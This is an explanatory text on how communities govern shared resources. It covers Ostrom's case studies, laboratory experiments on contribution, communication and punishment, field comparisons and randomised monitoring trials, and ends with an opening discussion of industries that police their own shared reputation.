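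Users who can change the rules can correct them as they learn what works, which is what the Los Angeles pumpers did. They also need a place to resolve disputes about what a rule means. Suppose each farmer must send one person for a day to clean the canal. If one sends a ten-year-old and nobody objects, the others will feel foolish for sending their strongest workers, and before long only children and old people will turn up. The Valencia court exists to settle such disputes before other farmers do the same.

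Outside governments can do great damage by assuming no local rules exist. When Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, villagers who had limited their use for generations began to strip them. The government reversed the policy in 1978, with encouraging results. Layers of organisation deal with problems that no single group can solve. Each Valencia canal governs itself, but the syndics of seven canals decide together when the low-water rules take effect. In Switzerland, overgrazing was rare, but it occurred where several villages shared one pasture without joint rules.

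### Why people obey, and why they watch

Ostrom borrowed the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi to explain why farmers obeyed the rules when the fine was only a few pennies. Levi had applied it to taxpayers, most of whom pay without anyone forcing them, although the state punishes the evaders it catches. Taxpayers keep paying as long as they believe that others pay too and that the government delivers what it promised. Ostrom thought that users of a lasting commons made a similar commitment to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others did.

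A fine then matters mainly because it shows the offender that the guards are watching and everyone else that cheats are caught and punished. If a usually honest farmer breaks the rules to save a dying crop, a heavy fine might only make him resentful. Penalties rise for repeat offenders, and Japanese villages could go as far as banishing them.

Ostrom found no case in which a single lapse ended cooperation for ever, as it does in some models of repeated play. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone knew that almost everyone else was taking wood illegally. The inspectors kept quiet because they thought the hardship would pass, and the villagers, who stole only out of desperation, did not destroy the forest.

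All this depends on somebody watching, which brings back the second-order dilemma, because a watcher bears the burden himself while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom's answer was that good rules make watching easy and benefit the watcher personally. In Murcia, south of Valencia, each farmer has the water for a fixed period. Suppose one keeps his gate open too long and takes 20 dollars' worth of water. The whole loss falls on the next farmer in line, who is already waiting by the canal. If 100 farmers shared the loss instead, each would lose 20 cents, and none would give up an hour to prevent it.

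Fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, achieve the same thing at sea by drawing lots for fishing spots each September and then moving one spot along every day. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the crew assigned to it that day. Watchers can also profit from the job. The *Gewalthaber* kept half the fines, and the guards in Japanese villages could keep the sake they demanded from trespassers. Even a watcher who catches nobody learns that the others are complying, so he can safely do the same.

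This solution is only partial because it works best when people can see one another and when cheating hurts a particular person. Groundwater users can't see how much their neighbours are pumping, so the Los Angeles users had to pay for meters and a watermaster, which cost between two and three dollars an acre-foot in 1985. They could afford this because groundwater was more than 100 dollars an acre-foot cheaper than imported water and the state paid part of the bill.

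### What Ostrom accepted from Hardin and Olson

Ostrom wrote that Hardin's and Olson's models were "not wrong". She agreed that people who act separately, distrust one another and care little about the future will ruin a resource they share. She thought this explained the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries. For decades, the Los Angeles pumpers behaved much as Hardin would have predicted.

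Ostrom objected to Hardin's assumption that users cannot change the rules. In her version of the herders' game, the two herders can agree to share the meadow and hire someone to enforce the agreement. Each then earns 10 minus his share of the enforcer's fee, so the contract is worth signing as long as that share is below 10. If either refuses the terms, they are no worse off than before, whereas under the authority that judged correctly only 70% of the time, they ended at −1.4. She did not present this as a cure-all, since herders can misjudge how much grass there is and an enforcer can fail to do his job.

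Valencia's farmers practise something very like the "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" that Hardin proposed in his original essay, so Ostrom's dispute was mainly with the narrower choice he offered in 1978, between private enterprise and socialism. In *The Drama of the Commons*, Dietz and Ostrom (2002) also traced his analysis to the assumption that people are strictly self-interested. Most of the explanations in *Governing the Commons* would hold even if that assumption were true. However, Ostrom added in her Nobel lecture that simply letting people talk had reduced overuse in laboratory experiments, which standard game theory does not predict.

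Ostrom agreed with Olson that a common interest is not enough to make people act. The long-lasting institutions she studied made heavy use of what he called selective incentives, such as fines, missed turns and damaged reputations. Pasadena also fits his theory fairly well. From 1914 to 1923 the city captured floodwater and let it sink into the Raymond Basin at its own expense, as the largest member of a privileged group might. By the 1930s it was no longer willing to do so while the others paid nothing.

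Olson explained less about how a group comes to have such incentives. Better information was almost the only means he knew of making members' conduct more noticeable, whereas the resource users Ostrom studied wrote rules that put the right person in a position to notice, such as the next farmer at the gate. Her cases do not show that large, anonymous groups can do the same. The West Basin had about 500 parties, but 19 of them pumped 85% of the water. Her largest systems were organized in layers, which resemble the federations of small groups that Olson thought could succeed.

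Ostrom also thought that theorists exaggerated the difficulty of starting a new institution, because they treated it as one large collective good that somebody had to pay for before anyone benefited. The West Basin users began with an association that charged modest dues. The association gave them a shared understanding of the basin, which made it easier to negotiate a cut in pumping, and the cut raised water levels before they had to pay for anything bigger.

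## Laboratory experiments on contributing, talking and punishing

Ostrom could not say how Valencia's farmers would have behaved without their Thursday court, because she could not observe the same farmers without it. In a laboratory, experimenters can make that kind of comparison by randomly assigning people to groups that play the same game for money, then changing one rule for some of the groups. If the groups' behaviour differs by more than chance would explain, the rule change caused the difference, at least for those people and those sums of money.

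### The contribution game

In the standard experiment on collective goods, each person gets some tokens every round and privately decides how many to keep and how many to put into a group account. A token kept is worth one cent to its owner. A token in the account pays *r* cents to every member, whoever put it there. This *r* is the marginal per-capita return. A member who starts with *z* tokens and gives *b* of them earns

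(*z* − *b*) + *r* × (total given by the group)

The game is a social dilemma, like the flooding lane, if *r* is below one but *nr*, the total payout from one token to all *n* members, is above one.

Suppose four people have 50 tokens each, *r* is 0.3, and they give 50, 30, 10 and 0 tokens. The account then holds 90 tokens and pays each person 27 cents.

| Gives | Keeps | Gets from the account | Earns |
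|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 27 | 27 cents |
| 30 | 20 | 27 | 47 cents |
| 10 | 40 | 27 | 67 cents |
| 0 | 50 | 27 | 77 cents |

Each would have earned 60 cents if all four had given everything, and 50 if nobody had given anything.

Players who care only about money, and expect the same of others, should give nothing, even over several rounds, if they know which round is last. Nobody can respond to what happens in the last round, so nobody gives then. Giving in the round before is then pointless too, and so on back to the first. But real participants in small groups usually start by giving 30% to 50% of their tokens and then give less from round to round, according to Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*.

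Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, found evidence that giving does not fall simply because players learn that it does not pay. In two groups of ten that played 40 rounds with *r* at 0.3, average giving fell from 57.5% to 6.8%. The experimenters then recruited ten of these players for a 60-round game. Although all ten had seen giving collapse, they gave 51% in the first round and still gave 19.2% in the last. Giving also fell more slowly in the longer games, so participants seem to have considered how many rounds remained in which cooperation could pay off.

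Another reason for the decline is that many people give only if others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half would give more as that average rose, though usually a little less than the average itself. About 30% would give nothing whatever the others did. When such people play together, the conditional givers keep finding that the others gave less than they had hoped, so they cut back.

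### What happens when the group grows

When experimenters add members to a group, they can keep *r* fixed, as with a weather forecast, which is worth no less to each person when more people use it, or let it fall, as when newcomers use up part of the good. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tested both cases with groups of four and ten. With *r* fixed, group size had no significant effect, though the groups of ten tended to give more. The larger groups gave less only when *r* fell as the group grew.

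Critics replied that ten people are still a small group, so Isaac and colleagues tested groups of up to 100. No laboratory had that many seats, so most of their participants made one decision every few days at a campus computer, for up to three extra points on a course grade. With *r* at 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of four and ten. With *r* at 0.75, group size made no discernible difference.

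The groups of 100 gave 30% to 40% of their tokens in the later rounds. That figure includes the 35% to 45% of members who missed the deadline in those rounds, for whom the computer recorded a contribution of zero. The students who made a decision must therefore have given more than half of their tokens on average.

Isaac and colleagues then cut *r* to 0.03 for groups of 40, and giving dropped to the low levels they had seen in small groups with *r* at 0.3. Each token given was worth a total of 1.2 cents to a group of 40 with *r* at 0.03, the same as to a group of four with *r* at 0.3.

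Weimann and colleagues ran the largest test, with 5,160 participants in laboratories at four German universities linked by internet. In each of ten rounds, each participant had 1.20 euros to keep or give. With *r* at 0.02, someone who gave it all got back 2.4 cents. The table shows the share of their money that participants gave in some conditions.

| Members | Return to each member (*r*) | Return to the whole group (*nr*) | First round | Last round | All rounds |
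|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 26.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 34.8% | 5.2% | 15.5% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |

With *r* fixed at 0.04, average giving more than doubled as groups grew from 30 to 100 people, presumably because each euro given then did more good in total. Adding people therefore did not in itself make anyone less generous.

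Weimann and colleagues went further and rejected Olson's claim that large groups with tiny individual returns will fail. They pointed out that groups of 100 with *r* at 0.04 gave about as much as groups of eight with *r* at 0.25. But a euro given in those large groups produced four euros in total, and only two in the small ones. Olson's model holds the total gain fixed and spreads it over more people, so it is fairer to compare groups of eight and groups of 100 when a euro produces two euros in both. In that comparison, the groups of 100 gave half as much as the groups of eight, and under 4% by the last round. That supports Olson's claim that larger groups give less, though not his prediction that a latent group gets nothing.

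Spreading the benefit more thinly did not always change how much people gave. When a euro produced only 1.20 euros, groups of 20, 30 and 60 all gave between 10% and 12%. Weimann and colleagues think people give when it is obvious that everyone would gain if everyone gave. They measure this by how far *r* exceeds 1/*n*, the level at which cooperation breaks even. This gap is 0.125 for the groups of eight and 0.01 for the groups of 100 with the lowest return. It predicted average giving better than the other measures they tried.

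The contribution game leaves out two of Olson's reasons for expecting large groups to fail. The experimenters had already assembled the group and explained what everyone could gain, so participants did not have to organise themselves. Participants also learned only the total or average contribution, so a group of eight could not praise or snub particular members as a small club can.

Results for shared resources are similarly mixed. Scott Allison and David Messick found in 1985 that groups of three kept a common pool going longer than groups of six. Most later experiments of this kind found no significant effect of group size, but their groups rarely had as many as ten people.

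### A common-pool resource in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Elinor Ostrom and the economists Walker and Gardner (1992) designed a game about overuse to study whether people can keep agreements that no outsider enforces. Their title is a reply to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words.

Ostrom (1999), in *Tragedies of the Commons*, set out the game and its results. Eight people each get tokens to invest every round. A token in a safe market earns five cents, like an hour of work at a fixed wage. Tokens in the other market behave like fishing effort. If the group invests *X* tokens there in total, they produce

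23*X* − 0.25*X*²

cents, which the investors share in proportion to what each put in. The first few tokens earn far more than the wage, but each extra token lowers the return on all the others. The group's gain over the wage is 18*X* − 0.25*X*², which is largest at 36 tokens, where it is 324 cents. A participant who considers only his own earnings keeps investing beyond that point, because the other seven bear most of the loss. If all eight reason this way, each invests eight tokens, making 64 in all, and the gain shrinks to 128 cents, or 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens it disappears.

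Some groups had ten tokens per person and others had 25. Since the best total is 36 in both cases, the extra tokens only made overuse easier. The table gives the average gain as a share of the maximum.

| Condition | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 37% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | close to 100% | 62% |
| Fines set by the experimenters, no discussion | not run | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the improvement |
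| One discussion, then fines set by the experimenters | not run | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Fines the group chose for itself | not run | 93% |
| Chance to choose fines, but no agreement | not run | 56% |

Without communication, groups with ten tokens did about as badly as theory predicts. Groups with 25 would have done slightly better by not investing in the resource at all. Participants tended to increase their investment until returns collapsed, then cut back and start again.

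### Why unenforceable promises worked

In the discussion conditions, participants left their screens, sat facing one another and talked, then went back to invest in private. Afterwards they could see the group's total investment but not how much each person had invested. Game theorists call this kind of discussion "cheap talk", because a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma will promise anything and then do whatever earns the most.

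Yet participants with ten tokens broke their agreements only 19 times in 368 decisions. They used the discussions to work out the best total investment and divide it up, and they complained when the next total was too high. Ostrom quoted one complaint, "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". She reported that such complaints were often enough to bring the culprit back into line, although nobody knew who it was. Many participants evidently disliked breaking their word. If that dislike is strong enough, it has the same effect as the herder's fear of losing his standing in the village, and turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game, in which talk can help.

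A single discussion also helped, but less than repeated ones. A group that talks only once cannot later scold anyone or repair an agreement that members have begun to break.

Participants with 25 tokens broke more of their promises (13%). When a group had agreed to invest four tokens each, the screen showed a gain of 81 cents a round for a lone cheat, compared with 45 cents with ten tokens, although the experimenters paid out only half of the amount shown. Cheats with more tokens also did more damage. If two of the eight broke that agreement and invested all ten of their tokens, the group would still get 95% of the maximum gain. If the two had 25 tokens and each invested 22, the most profitable amount when everyone else keeps the agreement, the group would get only 21%, and the others would have good reason to think the agreement had failed.

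With either endowment, subjects gained less than half a dollar a round by breaking their word. By contrast, a farmer in Valencia who kept his irrigation gate shut might lose a crop. These experiments show that a promise can keep people from giving in to a small temptation, but not how large a temptation it can overcome.

When endowments are unequal, the group also has to decide who should cut back more. In *The Role of Communication in Resolving Commons Dilemmas* (1994), Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and James Walker gave some participants more tokens than others. Groups had to choose between rules such as equal investments and cuts in proportion to endowment, much as the pumpers in the Raymond Basin did. Groups that could talk still earned well more than groups that could not. Unequal wealth therefore need not prevent agreement among people who can see one another's position and meet repeatedly.

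In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), Daniel Balliet combined 45 results from experiments on many kinds of social dilemma. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect for a psychological experiment. Talking face to face raised it by 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for written messages. Communication also helped larger groups more than smaller ones.

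In nearly all these games, a promise affected only the people who made it. Outside the laboratory, an agreement can benefit its members and harm everybody else, as when Olson's firms restrict output to keep prices up. Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had participants play rival firms in groups of two to eight, and found that letting them chat raised their profits. A computer simulated the customers who paid the higher prices, so even this experiment did not test whether people keep a promise when keeping it hurts real people.

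### Paying to punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) made punishment a major subject of research. Groups of four played the contribution game. In some rounds, each participant then saw what the other three had given and could pay to reduce their earnings, without learning their names. A selfish player would never pay to punish, because of the second-order dilemma.

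Participants punished anyway, and the less someone had given compared with the rest, the more he lost. When the same four people stayed together, contributions rose almost to the maximum with punishment and fell towards zero without it. Punishment also raised contributions when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, although a punisher could then expect to gain little if a free rider gave more later. Anger at free riders seems to explain the punishment better than self-interest does.

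Punishment can also work in larger groups. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, compared groups of four and 40. With *r* fixed, punishment raised efficiency more in the groups of 40, even though 40 people find it hard to coordinate who punishes whom. When *r* shrank as the group grew, punishment lost much of its effect on contributions.

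Participants sometimes also punish people who cooperate. In the fining experiments that Ostrom described, some participants who had been fined took what she called "blind revenge" on those who had invested least in the resource, whom they suspected of imposing the fines. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the same contribution game with students in 16 cities. In Boston and Copenhagen, participants directed almost all their punishment at people who had given less than they had. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, they also punished many people who had given as much as they had or more.

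When participants could punish each other, those in Boston gave about 90% of their tokens on average, while those in Athens gave less than 30%. Participants punished cooperators more often in countries where surveys found weaker disapproval of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These are correlations across 16 groups of students, so they cannot establish why the cities differed. But the differences do show that a result from students in one rich country may not hold for students elsewhere, let alone for fishers or company directors.

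Punishment also costs both the punisher and the target money. Over ten rounds, these losses often cancel the gains from higher contributions. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared games of ten and 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*. In the longer game, groups that could punish came to cooperate so reliably that they seldom needed to, and they ended up with more money than groups that could not. Experiments that last an hour may therefore understate the benefits of punishment in a village where people expect to be neighbours for life.

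### Fines without talk

Punishment has done less well in games about shared resources. In the 25-token game, groups that could fine but not talk were no better off after paying for the fines. Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan tested punishment and discussion again in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2016). They noted that most evidence for punishment came from contribution games in which every token given is worth the same as the last. In a fishery, the harm from one more boat depends on how many are already there. When they built this into their game, talking raised both cooperation and the yield, but the power to punish raised neither, whether or not participants could also talk.

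Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues found a similar result with a resource that grew back. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a university news release, describes how participants moved figures around a shared screen to collect tokens. They were willing to pay to impose penalties, but penalties increased the harvest only when participants could also communicate. One likely reason is that people who have not talked do not know what counts as taking too much, so those who are fined learn little about what to do differently.

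In the 25-token game, the groups that chose their own fines got the best results. Four of the six groups that had the choice adopted an agreement with fines, and their members broke it only 4% of the time. The rate was 42% in the two groups that did not adopt fines. Ostrom took this as evidence that people are more likely to obey rules they make themselves. But the experimenters did not decide at random which groups adopted fines, so these four may have contained more cooperative people.

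Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*. Their participants voted on whether to fine anyone who exploited a cooperating partner. A computer then randomly either applied the result of the vote or imposed a rule itself, so the same fine could come about either way. The fine raised cooperation more when it came from the vote, even after the researchers allowed for how each person had voted. This supports Ostrom's view that taking part in making a rule increases compliance, at least when someone else has already drawn up the options and will collect the fines.

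These experiments differ in so many details that it is hard to tell which ones matter. Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand, Duncan Watts and Abdullah Almaatouq (2025) therefore varied 14 features of the contribution game at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on participants' earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. The best predictor of that effect was whether participants could communicate.

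## Comparisons of many commons and field trials

Laboratory stakes are small, so researchers have also tested Ostrom's principles on real commons that she had not used to derive them. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) gathered 91 later studies relevant to the principles, including 31 that never mentioned them.

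Two people scored each study from one (strong evidence against the principles) to five (strong evidence for them), and kept the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and statistical studies 3.50, but the nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33. Studies based on field evidence therefore tended to support the principles, and much of the criticism was theoretical.

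Cox and colleagues then took 77 cases from these studies and recorded whether users had managed the resource well over the long term and which principles they had followed. They split three principles in two because each contained two separate claims. The table leaves out cases with too little information about a principle to judge whether it was followed.

| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
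|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4A. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
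| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Recognition by government | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

If a principle matters, it should be common among the successes and rare among the failures. Accountable monitors and proportional benefits fit this pattern best. Two forests in Nepal show why accountability might matter. In one, households paid and supervised two guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber.

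Nesting had the weakest support, and its link with success narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Support for government recognition was only slightly stronger. Most of the failed cases had both features, so a community can ruin its forest even when the government does not interfere.

### Survivors and coders

A common objection to this kind of evidence is that researchers prefer to write about commons that have survived. Cox and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they had many failures to compare with the successes. But villages that never organised anything are probably still missing, because they give a researcher little to describe. The table therefore can't show how likely a community is to succeed if it adopts the principles.

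The coding is open to doubt too. The figures for proportional benefits rest on only 22 of the 77 cases, and a researcher who admires Ostrom may look harder for her principles in a thriving fishery than in a ruined one. Cox and colleagues found no sign of this bias. Studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97, slightly more than the 3.82 for field studies that tested them by name. However, Cox and colleagues did not have a second person code every case.

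Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, using teams of three coders and a stricter definition of success. A case counted as a success only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users were free of serious conflict and distrust. By this standard, 39 cases had succeeded and 30 had failed. The new coders disagreed with the old ones often enough that Baggio and colleagues called for better coding guidelines, but the overall pattern was the same. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles and half-principles in the table, and failures had 4.3.

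| | Succeeded with fewer than six | Succeeded with more than nine |
|---|---|---|
| **Irrigation** | 30% | 86% |
| **Forests** | 20% | 83% |
| **Fisheries** | 0% | 100% |

### Which combinations work

Baggio and colleagues also asked which principles have to occur together. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a combination of features and looks for combinations that reliably go with success. Most of the successful combinations included clear resource boundaries, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and a way to resolve conflicts, though none of these was enough alone.

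The method needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Eleven principles that can each be present or absent make 2,048 possible combinations, so 27 cases can cover very few of them. Baggio and colleagues filled the gaps in the other cases, first by assuming that every unreported principle was absent and then by assuming that it was present, and the combinations associated with success changed. A simpler finding held up better: rules that fitted local conditions and benefits that matched contributions often occurred together in successful cases and rarely in failures, whether people shared water, trees or fish.

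The other principles seemed to matter more for some resources than for others. Clear limits on who may fish are especially useful when the fish move over a large area, because nobody can watch all of it. Accountable monitors seemed more important for forests and canals than for fisheries. But for 13 of the 20 fisheries, the coders could not tell whether monitors were accountable, so part of this difference may come from what the original researchers left out.

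A larger study of fisheries found that the best predictor of success was a strong local leader, which is not on Ostrom's list. In *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (2011), Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo examined 130 fisheries that governments and fishers managed together. They scored each on eight outcomes, such as sustainable catches, more abundant fish, higher prices and a stronger community. Forty percent did well on at least six, and 17% did well on one or none. The next best predictors were catch quotas, social cohesion and protected areas.

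Leaders may solve the problem of who goes first, much as Olson's critics expected political entrepreneurs to do. But a researcher who already knows that a fishery has prospered may be more likely to describe its leader as strong. Social cohesion is also hard to separate from community empowerment, which was one of the outcomes.

### Why middle-sized groups did best

Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) tested this in *Group Size and Collective Action*, using forest councils in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya. These councils make rules about cutting fodder and firewood, and many hire a guard. Medium-sized groups were the most likely to pay for effective guarding.

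Agrawal and Goyal's explanation starts from the fact that a village cannot hire part of a guard. Suppose a guard costs 300 dollars a year and no household will pay more than 10. A village of 20 households can raise at most 200 dollars, so it has no guard even if every household pays. A larger village has more households to contribute, but it also has more trouble keeping non-payers out of the forest. If the share of households that don't pay is 10% in a village of 20, 50% in a village of 100 and 90% in a village of 180, the villages raise 180, 500 and 180 dollars. If the share rises steadily with village size in this way, only villages of 37 to 163 households can afford the guard.

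Free riding grows with the size of the village, as Olson predicted. He argued that small groups have an advantage because one member may gain enough from a shared good to pay for all of it. In a poor village no household can afford to do that, and a very small village cannot pay for the good even by pooling its money.

Middle-sized groups also did best in Wolong, a giant panda reserve in China's Sichuan province, though groups there were much smaller. From 2001 the reserve paid about 1,100 households to watch for illegal logging, alone or in groups of up to 16. In *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) combined household surveys with satellite maps of the forest. Households could not choose their partners or their piece of forest, so cooperative people could not have sorted themselves into groups of a certain size. The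 reserve gave larger groups the more distant forest, but Yang and colleagues found that distance did not explain the results.

Households in groups of eight or nine spent the most time monitoring the forest, about nine days a year each. Forest cover also grew most under groups of nine, by about 16% between 2001 and 2007.

Yang and colleagues attributed the peak to two opposing effects. Each extra household made free riding more likely, but larger groups were also more likely to punish members who did not do their share, and punishment reduced free riding. But their estimates do not fully explain the peak. If the effects add up, the stronger enforcement cancels little more than a third of the free riding that each new household adds. Something else must have helped the middle-sized groups, perhaps the larger pool of labour that Yang and colleagues also mentioned.

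Wolong is also a weak test of Olson's theory. If inspectors found illegal logging, every household in the group lost the same amount of its payment, unless the group had reported the culprit. A household in a group of ten therefore had about as much at stake as one in a group of two, whereas in Olson's model the household in the larger group would have had much less at stake.

### Do the rules cause the success?

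Comparing successful and failed commons cannot show whether their rules caused the difference. A study of community forests in Kumaon found that forests were in better condition where guards worked more months of the year. But when Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya in 2006, those with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers were hiring guards because the forests were already in poor condition, so a simple comparison would have wrongly suggested that guards were harmful.

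Rules and success may also share a cause. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of "mutually vulnerable" people, who knew one another and expected to keep dealing with one another. Such a community might write good rules for its forest, but it might have looked after the forest nearly as well without them.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) directly measured people's willingness to cooperate. They had members of 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia play a contribution game for money, and used the method of Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr to identify conditional cooperators, who give more if others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, judged by the number of young trees. Conditional cooperators also spent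 more time on patrol, which suggests how their attitude could affect the trees.

This result links the laboratory with the field, since answers in a short game predicted the state of a real forest. It also gives some support to the shared-cause objection, because the groups differed in character as well as in rules. In a later paper, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi found that groups had the best forests when they had both formal rules on use and many conditional cooperators. Having only one did not produce the same result. The finding held when he accounted for pre-existing differences between groups and for people not having joined them at random. If he is right, cooperative people still need rules, and copying a successful village's rules may achieve little where few people are willing to cooperate.

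### Randomised trials of monitoring

The most direct way to separate the effect of a rule from that of the kind of community that adopts it is to introduce the rule in communities chosen at random. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, tested one of Ostrom's principles, monitoring, this way in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Local partners helped 400 communities start monitoring their shared forests, groundwater or rivers, and the researchers compared them with 347 communities that got no help.

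Most of the 400 communities monitored regularly for a year. On average across the six countries, people used less of the resource, knew more about it and were more satisfied with how it was managed, all by modest amounts. The comparison includes communities that hardly monitored, so it probably understates the effect of monitoring where people do it.

The results also varied widely around the average. In the Peruvian Amazon, Tara Slough, Jacob Kopas and Johannes Urpelainen trained villagers to check satellite alerts of deforestation and paid them to patrol. The programme cut the loss of tree cover by about half in the first year and by about a fifth in the second. In Uganda, Sabrina Eisenbarth, Louis Graham and Anouk Rigterink found no effect of monitoring on overall forest use. They saw signs that people had moved some of their cutting to unmonitored forest, so measuring only the monitored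 forest could have made the programme look successful.

*Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few of the 80 communities that received the monitoring programme took it up, despite careful preparation. Communities were less likely to take it up if their leaders, or the residents generally, found it hard to coordinate. This illustrates the second-order dilemma, in which a community that struggles to act together also struggles to organise the monitoring that would help it do so.

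The trials therefore show that monitoring can help even when outsiders introduce it to communities that would not have thought of it themselves. They provide less evidence about whether users will start or pay for monitoring on their own, because the partners organized and funded much of it. The trials also tested only one principle, for about a year. The comparative studies suggest that the principles work in combination, and some of Ostrom's commons took generations to develop theirs.

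### Markets, power and inequality

Cox and colleagues accepted the criticism that the principles are incomplete. Reefs in Papua New Guinea, for example, were more likely to be overfished if they lay close to a market. Outside trade can raise the price of a catch. It can also give people other ways to earn a living, so they have less reason to protect the resource. The review did not include systems much larger than a community, so it could not establish whether the principles apply to them.

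A more basic criticism is that a commons can last for centuries and still be unfair to some of its members. Frances Cleaver, who studied village water supplies in Zimbabwe, warned that people may formally participate while the powerful make the decisions. The comparative studies are poorly suited to detecting this. Cox and colleagues counted a case as a success if it managed the environment well, regardless of who bore the burden. Even the stricter definition that Baggio and colleagues used could miss an injustice if nobody dared to dispute it.

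Evaluations of people's welfare show more mixed results. *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* summarises two. Community management in Tanzania improved food security somewhat but had no measurable effect on wealth or health. In Namibia health improved, but school attendance fell behind that in communities outside the programme.

Power can also affect who does the work. In Wolong, households with strong ties to local leaders spent about half as much time on monitoring as others. Yang and colleagues thought that loggers avoided these households' forest because of the households' standing, and knew of no case in which officials had ignored illegal logging. They may well be right, but the same pattern would appear in a survey if well-connected households were leaving the patrols to their neighbours.

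In *Participatory Exclusions, Community Forestry, and Gender* (2001), the economist Bina Agarwal described how community forestry rules could burden women. Forestry groups in India and Nepal often let their forests recover by banning firewood collection. The men who dominated the committees seldom gathered firewood, while women had to walk further for it or cook with poorer fuel. In a 2009 comparison of such groups, Agarwal found that forests had recovered better where more women sat on the committee. One reason may be that women who have helped to make a rule are more willing to follow it and to report people who break it.

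## Industries that tried to police themselves

The villagers in Ostrom's cases competed for water or grass, but they were also neighbours. Companies in the same industry seldom have such ties, and many of them gain when a rival does badly. Yet companies in several industries have written common rules and tried to enforce them, sometimes because an accident at one company had hurt all the others.

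### A shared reputation

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains that outsiders can't easily tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm lowers their opinion of the rest. Regulators may have the same difficulty. The US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

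Investors seem to expect this kind of harm. In one study Barnett and King cited, a drug company's recall lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1% on average, although the rivals might have hoped to pick up its customers. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shareholders lost more than those of the company that made the mistake.

Suppose an accident costs the firm that has it $100 million and each of its nine rivals $20 million. A safety measure that cuts a firm's yearly chance of an accident by ten percentage points is then worth $10 million a year to that firm and $28 million to the industry. If the measure costs $15 million a year, no firm will adopt it alone, though each would be $13 million a year better off if all ten adopted it.

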